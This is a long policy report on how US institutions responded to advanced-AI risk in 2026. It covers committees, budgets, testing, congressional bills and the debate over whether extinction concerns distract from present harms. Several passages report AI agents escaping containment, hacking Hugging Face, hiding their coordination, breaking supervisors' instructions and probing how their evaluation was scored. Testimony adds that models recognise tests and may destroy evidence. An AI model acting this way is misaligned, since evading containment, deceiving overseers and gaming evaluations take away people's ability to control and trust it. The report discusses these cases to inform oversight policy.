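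- writing a "proactive policy" for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
- forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI
- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against its use
- planning how people could override advanced AI, and how to keep human judgement in decisions where practical
- estimating the money, staff and infrastructure needed

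On paper, this easily meets the test of planning in official documents. It names responsible people, defines their task, sets a deadline, and requires them to plan for human override, which directly addresses loss of control. It also goes well beyond Hegseth's strategy, which was issued three weeks after the bill became law and did not mention AGI. It covers reliability only indirectly, through the evaluation and oversight of future systems, and does not list fairness among the duties.

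Congress gave the committee no money or staff of its own, however, and its members already have demanding jobs. The committee had apparently published nothing by early December 2026, though it may have met in private, and its report is not due until 31 January 2027. The unclassified part of the report must be public, so outsiders will soon be able to judge the work. The committee's authority expires at the end of 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers.

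Some members of Congress care most about the committee's work on rivals. In March 2026 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on it within 60 days. His letter cites expert predictions that AI may soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks suggested six areas of focus, all tied to competition with China. They included whether self-improving AI could give either side a lasting lead, but not whether the Pentagon could lose control of its own systems. In June Harrigan (2026), a House Republican from North Carolina, proposed a Pentagon cell to track adversaries' progress towards AGI.

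### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the force's name does not show that it was set up for AI beyond human ability. In a social media post quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he told the force to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests.

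*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority and no budget. It has more influence than this suggests, because its leaders run agencies that have both. They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law; Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon, whose post also gives him a seat on the AI Futures Steering Committee.

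The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure; biological risks and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest to loss of control. It could also include reliability, since accountability might cover a model's mistakes. Unfair treatment is not among the three subjects.

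Michael is building a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other problems to the government. The Force's leaders warned companies that slow notification "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but their first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. They may leave much of the work to the companies. Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

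Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will help Clayton run a working group on the companies' voluntary commitments, but his office is already stretched. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says the office has a few dozen staff and a large mandate, and that some of its AI specialists had recently left. A committee of senior officials can give orders quickly, but it needs specialists who understand the incident reports.

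### Money for present failures

In the United States, agencies that dealt with unfair lenders and employers long before AI also handle many present failures of AI. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The chain's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents. The lawyers who brought the case were doing AI enforcement, but the FTC also pursues fraud and false advertising, so its total budget does not show what the case cost.

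The FTC now also works on concerns about human-level AI. Ferguson opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their testing environments. Therefore, not all of the FTC's consumer protection budget can be counted as spending on present failures, even if every case were about AI.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces civil rights law at work, has a budget of more than $400 million a year, but that total does not show how much it spends on cases about hiring software. Its work can also change while its budget stays the same. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Hiring software often discriminates in this way, because it can reject more applicants of one race without using race as an input.

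The administration has also assigned lawyers to the task force that Trump ordered against state AI laws. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. Adding legal staff for AI can therefore reduce protection from the failures of present AI systems.

Standards and measurement are the least visible part of the spending. In 2019 NIST tested facial recognition software and found that some algorithms falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Such tests give regulators and buyers figures they could not easily get from a vendor. Research on measuring reliability is harder to classify as work on present failures or on human-level AI, since a better way to detect errors in a chatbot may also help with a much more capable agent.

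Governments also have to test the systems they use. Under White House rules from April 2025, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it and then monitor it. They must stop using systems that fall short unless a senior official grants a waiver. In 2024, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. They usually pay for testing out of a project's ordinary budget, so an agency that tests carefully may report the same spending as one that only fills in the form.

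In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions analysed a model that helps choose which benefit claims to investigate and found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A similar check could have helped the Dutch parents, and it does not require a national institute. But the findings became widely known only after campaigners obtained them through a freedom of information request, and internal checks are less useful when officials can withhold bad results.

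### Counting one year's American spending

The American figures for fiscal 2026 show how much the result depends on definitions. Congress appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of that $55 million, $10 million was for CAISI and $45 million for the rest of NIST's AI work.

| What counts | Advanced AI | Present failures | Which gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
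| Only CAISI, the one centre with its own allocation | $10 million | Nothing | Advanced AI |
| CAISI against all of NIST's other AI work | $10 million | $45 million | Present failures, by 4.5 to 1 |
| CAISI and half of NIST's other AI work against the other half | $32.5 million | $22.5 million | Advanced AI, by 1.4 to 1 |
| CAISI against all of NIST's other AI work and a fortieth of the employment commission's budget | $10 million | At least $55 million | Present failures, by at least 5.5 to 1 |

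The half and the fortieth are illustrative assumptions, but neither is absurd. NIST could reasonably describe research on how models work as useful for both worries. A commission that enforces workplace civil rights might spend one dollar in forty on work related to software that screens job applicants, although under current priorities it may spend much less.

Even the $10 million for CAISI overstates spending on human-level AI. The centre mostly examines models that companies already sell or are about to release, and its work on cyberattacks and weapons concerns misuse more than loss of control. If only a quarter of its budget went to loss of control, the total would be $2.5 million. The Pentagon's committee and the Super Intelligence Force would add nothing because neither has a budget, although their members' time has some value.

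A campaigner for either side could pick an accurate figure from the table that makes the other side look favoured, but the table cannot show which of the two worries the United States spends more on. As with the document counts, more money for present failures would not prove that policymakers worry more about them, because far more organisations use AI than build frontier models.

### Testing companies' claims

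The national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 thought the government could not check for itself what AI companies told it. In the central finding, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, respondents complained of "chronic underinvestment in test and evaluation", no independent evaluation process and no reliable way to measure what frontier models can do. Without its own benchmarks, the government has to take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement". Some also feared that relying on the industry's expertise would lead to regulatory capture.

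This finding comes from written answers, so it has no percentage, and most respondents already worked on AI. But CAISI's budget makes the complaint believable. In their foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner write that the Pentagon's early AI projects spent years trying to close the same gap. Better tests would achieve little if nobody had the job of responding to the results, and respondents also thought that no institution had a way to act on a warning sign of loss of control.

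The gap matters for both worries. If a company sold the Pentagon an agent that reads satellite images and recommends where to send patrols, officials would need to know whether it still recognised vehicles in snow (robustness) and whether it would ever hide an error from its supervisors (control). To answer either question, the government would need access to the system, its own test cases and staff who could tell a good result from a lucky one. Many respondents considered detailed human checking necessary, but it is hard to do at the speed the Pentagon wants.

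Ordinary computer security also helps with both worries. Experts in the survey expected basic security failures to be a major cause of loss of control, as well as of theft and attacks on AI systems. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would shift money away from cybersecurity and standards and increase it for AI, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). Congress often changes such proposals substantially. If it accepted this one, CAISI could grow while the defences that would limit an escaped agent got weaker.

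In June 2026 Trump took some steps to improve the testing of AI models. An executive order asked leading developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing*. The National Security Agency would use classified benchmarks to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. A separate security memorandum addressed the infrastructure for testing and evaluation, according to *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that welcomed the memorandum.

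These steps would mostly help the government find cyber and national security risks. Companies can refuse to give early access, and civil rights lawyers are unlikely to see a classified benchmark or find it useful. The government could become much better at testing frontier models without learning anything new about the software its own benefits offices use.

Testing frontier models well will also get more expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that Britain's institute warned in July 2026 that tests with little computing power can understate what a model can do. An agent that fails to break into a network in an hour may succeed if the testers pay for it to keep trying for a week. A government with a small testing budget may therefore miss a dangerous ability and conclude that the model is safe. Checking a benefits system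 for bias is usually much cheaper, because the agency already holds the records and a few statisticians can compare the decisions, though someone must have the authority to publish what they find.

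## How Washington reacted to the incidents and warnings of 2026

In the most alarming AI incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, people who build AI warned that it could kill everyone. The year is a useful case study of whether alarm leads policymakers to act. By early December, members of Congress had made many statements, held a hearing on rogue agents and drafted some strong bills, but had passed no law that binds frontier developers. President Trump had called the danger a hoax, but his officials had later told companies to hire outside auditors.

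### From the May letter to the September warnings

On 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the House wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Representative Latta's office, 2026). Anthropic had reported that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of the flaws it discovered were still unpatched in April. Most of the letter's seven requests were about reporting and fixing such flaws.

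The signatories also wanted agencies to watch for sudden jumps in capability, including the ability to do AI research, because a model that helps build its successor could leave the government less time to respond. They wanted agencies to be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", so members who disagreed about AGI could sign the same letter. They asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written plan within 45, but did not ask for new duties on companies.

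Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that disagreements within the White House over how aggressive new rules should be had delayed action on frontier models. Trump's executive order on early government access to models followed on 2 June. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked about reports that CAISI, the federal testing centre, was under orders to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If the reports were right, the government was preparing to get earlier access to companies' models while telling the public less about them.

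Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. The agents tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. METR, which investigated the incident, found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The incident was a limited loss of control over systems far short of superintelligence. It was also a failure of reliability, because the agents did something other than their assigned job.

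On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. Three days later, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) urged Congress to open an investigation immediately.

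The most prominent warning came from Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before spending four months at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Coxon's account of what developers believe doesn't prove them right, but it is hard to dismiss as marketing because he gave up his equity to speak out. Four days after he resigned, Amodei called for companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

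### Kokotajlo's testimony

On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo gave senators a more detailed argument, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. They would then have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on the agents' own explanations to understand what was happening.

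He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to detect, because models increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they may learn to destroy the evidence as they get better at hacking. The agents in the July attack had reportedly gone through some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

Kokotajlo asked for much more openness about such incidents. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several and had given it six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to spend less of their computing power on AI research and development, perhaps 10% instead of the roughly half they spend by recent estimates. That would free about 40% for other work, such as safety research and serving customers. He suggested judging whether companies were serious about slowing down by whether progress towards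 automating AI research visibly slowed. This is a good test because companies cannot pass it just by making promises, but outsiders would need reliable figures on that progress.

### Responses in Congress

| Kind of response | What happened between May and early December |
|---|---|
| Statements | Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action in September |
| Hearings | A Senate subcommittee questioned experts about rogue agents |
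| Bills | Members proposed testing, shutdown mechanisms, liability and a ban on superintelligence |
| Votes | One senator blocked an attempt to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent |
| Laws | None that binds frontier developers |

When the calls for urgency came in September, the House had only a few working days left before a six-week election recess. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on a letter urging the speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Staying in Washington would have left members less time to campaign, a tiny sacrifice compared with a pause in AI development. The recess went ahead. Johnson argued that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

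At the 30 September hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, compared AI agents to other products. He said that if a company recklessly makes an agent and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the company should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A senator can support such a bill without expecting human-level AI, because it treats a rogue agent as a defective product.

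Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing law could apply to some of these cases. Criminal hacking laws fit them less well, because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for people. He favoured strict liability, under which even a careful developer pays for the harm its product causes. Hawley's recklessness standard would be less strict. Either rule gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but neither could make a company pay for damage exceeding its assets.

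Among the other senators, Republicans Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, raised fraud and harm to children. Democrats focused on mandatory standards and reviews. As in earlier hearings, the members largely disagreed about which danger mattered most.

The day before, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The AI bill's failure doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it.

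In July the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu said he could not name a single law with "any guardrails on AI" that House Republican leaders had passed this term (Representative Lieu's office, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). That was slightly unfair, because a 2025 law bans publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But that law addresses misuse and would have done nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

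### What became of the main proposals

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat, had the most developed plan for testing. Their bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control and foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. The bill is one of the few that could cover both human-level AI and the failures of present systems, though an unfair system would presumably count only if it affected a lot of people. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Blumenthal was still asking for support at the end of the month.

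Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A "kill switch" bill in July went further and would have authorised the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). A switch that only the company can use depends on the company's willingness to use it. Any switch also depends on someone noticing the problem in time, and the agents in July tried to hide what they were doing.

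On 10 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the most demanding proposal, which was to pause advanced AI development immediately and ban superintelligence permanently. The same day, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI. The plan would give up a great deal for the sake of caution, but Sanders announced it before releasing the text. He also defined superintelligence as a mind that is smarter than any human and can operate beyond human control, so a company could argue that its system was exempt because people still controlled it.

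Narrower versions of the idea have since gained support. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked his party's next Senate leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, which he linked directly to loss of control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wrote about jobs, energy bills, inequality, cyberattacks and biological risks, but not about systems that make mistakes or discriminate.

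The select committee has the widest support, probably because it commits nobody to a particular rule. A panel devoted solely to AI would help because responsibility is now scattered among committees on security, commerce, energy and employment. Lieu pitched the idea privately in the House, and Senators Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*) called for one in September. Hickenlooper added his support after the election. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, prefers a joint committee of both chambers and also wants mandatory independent evaluations (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

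A committee could build expertise that Congress lacks, but it could also give members a reason to wait. Some members disliked the proposal because it might take work away from their own committees. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy advocacy group, worry more about secrecy. They argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that Schumer wasted an opportunity in 2023 by conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private. Classified tests may require closed briefings, but voters can't tell whether legislators are acting on what they hear in them.

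### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the Hawley–Blumenthal and kill-switch bills will have to reintroduce them. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, they would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most legislation requires, and at least 11 to override a veto by Trump.

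Some Republicans are interested in AI safety legislation. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. They cited the July break-in, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat and one of the chairs, named loss of control among the dangers. More Republicans, 19, had signed the May letter. This may be partly because joining a caucus involves more work, but it also suggests that Republicans support action on cybersecurity more readily than on AI safety in general.

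In early December, members of Congress put forward more ambitious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
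| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator | Independent organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

As written, the SAFE AI Act would meet more of the tests of seriousness than any earlier federal bill described here, though it would perhaps sacrifice less than Sanders' pause. It could require companies to keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models, including today's, take unintended actions against outsiders. However, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it on the first day of January's session, they would start in July 2028, a few months before the end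 of Kokotajlo's even-odds period.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from June, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed overriding state laws on the development of models for three years. In September, Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, in combination with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Dropping the override has lost some Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

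The annual defence bill was another route, because Congress nearly always passes one and members attach unrelated laws to it. The 8 December text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has whole divisions on water projects and forests, but no division for any of the frontier AI bills. In the title on military research, the only section with artificial intelligence in its heading sets up a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, which could make present systems more robust but would not provide a kill switch.

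A different AI story dominated hearings in early December, when members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang of Nvidia over chips that had allegedly reached China. Congress can investigate an AI company vigorously when the issue is a rival getting American technology.

### Why some members held back

Many Republicans distrusted the people giving the warnings. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist and software entrepreneur, saw "a false sense of urgency" and pointed out that executives who fear their own technology could stop building it. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected large companies of using government to suppress competition. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, quotes both.

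Downing's point has some merit, though Amodei answers that no company can slow down much alone. Knott, like Sacks, was alleging regulatory capture. Neither objection applies well to Coxon, who had given up his shares, or to Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly.

Others doubted Congress more than they doubted the companies. Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject too complex to deal with by the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida wanted AI to have a kill switch but doubted that members knew enough to write the rules. He preferred to repeal Section 230, which shields online companies from liability for what other people post. Congress's lack of expertise is also an argument for funding independent testers. Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, wanted to act soon in case there was a "Chernobyl moment".

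Some of the scepticism came from Democrats. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. This lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported a select committee partly so that other people's staff could do the work. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it also shows how a member can support an institution for AI risk without taking the risk very seriously.

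### Trump's changing remarks

On 14 September, Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Obernolte read the remarks as an attack on excessive regulation, not on all oversight. His reading is generous given the word "hoax", but it fits what Trump did next.

On 29 September, Trump met AI executives and announced that they had signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits". He called it "morally binding", meaning a company would face no legal penalty for breaking it. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

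By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Trump had moved from denying the danger to accepting that it needed managing, but he had not accepted binding rules. His officials went further than he did in his speeches. The Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's approach to new releases as de facto approval. Companies may comply because they want government contracts or fear something stricter. Informal pressure can work faster than legislation,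 but a president can drop it at any time, and outsiders cannot easily find out what a company had to do to satisfy the administration.

### One country in an election year

These events are good evidence that a single frightening incident will not quickly force Congress to act. They are also evidence that legislators will pay attention to loss of control before it kills someone, because the July break-in gave members of both parties a reason to write bills even though it caused no known deaths.

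But it is unclear which event persuaded them, because Mythos, the break-in, Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown all came within six months, and the election gave politicians further reasons to talk about AI. More than half of midterm voters told pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined concerns about superintelligence with concerns about electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence that voters care about human-level AI.

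Five months is also a short time for Congress. Solender points out that crises often lead the parties to cooperate, citing the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that followed the pandemic and the Capitol riot of January 2021. Those laws passed between November 2021 and August 2022, many months after the shocks. Congress can move much faster, as it did in March 2020, when it passed a $2 trillion relief package two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency. By that standard, members in 2026 were worried about AI but did not treat it as an emergency.

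The result may not apply in other countries. A British government with a large majority can pass a law without winning over the opposition, and most governments have no leading AI companies lobbying them at home. American politicians also have more reason than most to fear that a slowdown would lose them a lead over China.

### The school in Minab

An alleged failure of present AI in the same year provides a rough comparison. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, and a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Palantir's targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI.

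AI's role is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if AI contributed to the deaths. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military building, the software could have worked as designed, and the fault would lie with the data and the people who trusted the result. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

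Human approval is a weaker safeguard at such speed. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so each target may have got more than 86 seconds of attention, but careful checking is still difficult at that pace. The national security officials surveyed that spring and summer feared the same problem with AI in nuclear weapons systems.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat in Congress, raised the use of AI in the war at the April roundtable. In October, senators from both parties proposed a bill on the Pentagon's use of commercial frontier models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but the accompanying guidance would be voluntary. The same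 month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to set firm limits on military AI in the defence bill.

Neither the break-in nor the strike had led to a binding law on AI by early December. The strike did far more harm, and it suggests that identifiable victims do not always bring political attention. Unlike the Dutch parents, the families in Minab would have to question a government at war with their country, and the Pentagon controls much of the evidence about why the school was hit.

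Outsiders could learn more about the rogue agents than about the faulty targeting. OpenAI gave independent investigators six days on its premises, which Kokotajlo considered far too little. The Pentagon has not yet made public even its own account of whether the main fault at Minab lay with the software, the data or the people who approved the strike, and each would need a different remedy. The comparison cannot show that Washington cares more about rogue agents than about faulty targeting, because war, secrecy and party loyalty affect the Minab case much more.

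## Whether concern about human-level AI displaces concern about present failures

Since 2023, critics have argued that warnings about human-level AI draw attention away from systems that already harm people. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In early 2024 a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophic risks, however.

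Researchers call this the distraction argument. It has four steps:

1. Policymakers have limited time, money and expertise.
2. Warnings about extinction or loss of control use up some of them.
3. Some of what the warnings use up would otherwise have gone to present failures.
4. Governments therefore do less about present failures than they would have done without the warnings.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds a moral objection critics often make, that the neglected harms fall most heavily on marginalised communities.

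*Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (Senninger and Seeberg, 2024) starts from the premise that policymakers have limited resources and must set priorities. Evidence is still needed to show that concern about human-level AI displaces concern about present failures. A senator who spends an afternoon on the risk of losing control of AI might otherwise have spent it on biased hiring software, or just as easily on farm subsidies. The senator might even learn enough about AI that afternoon to take an interest in hiring software later.

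People who call concern about human-level AI a "distraction" also assume that it matters less than present failures. If loss of control is the greater danger, it could be an improvement for policymakers to spend more time on it, even if they spent less on present failures. Evidence about attention can show whether one concern displaces the other, but people who disagree about the size of the risks will still disagree about whether the displacement is bad.

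### Three experiments on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test so far. The three online experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

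Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. That category is wider than present failures, because AI can spread misinformation or replace workers while doing what its user wants.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing so many makes a few flukes likely, so they adjusted their p-values upwards. By the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05 is evidence of a real effect.

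| What participants rated | First experiment to ask | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| How likely immediate harm is (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| How large the impact of immediate harm would be (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

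The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but concern about immediate harms stayed high. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

Only one result clearly suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of ten. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value in June, 0.45, implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of up to roughly 0.2 points is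 still possible.

The article's title is therefore slightly too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

A more serious limitation is that participants could rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas ministers have to divide a limited budget between them. The participants also read five short items once, but legislators may hear the same warnings for years.

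The main limitation is that the participants were members of the public rather than policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

Legislators also may not follow the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. Members tended to tweet more about AI in general after the public did, but they did not follow when the public tweeted more about its ethical implications. These data are old, and tweeting takes very little effort. Still, they suggest that public concern about biased software could hold steady while Congress loses interest.

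CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take their priorities partly from national politicians and partly from constituents, especially politically engaged partisans. An average across thousands of survey participants could therefore hide a change among the constituents legislators listen to most.

### An experiment on state legislators

The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested legislators themselves, though on a different question: whether stories or expert information would get more attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States in late 2021.

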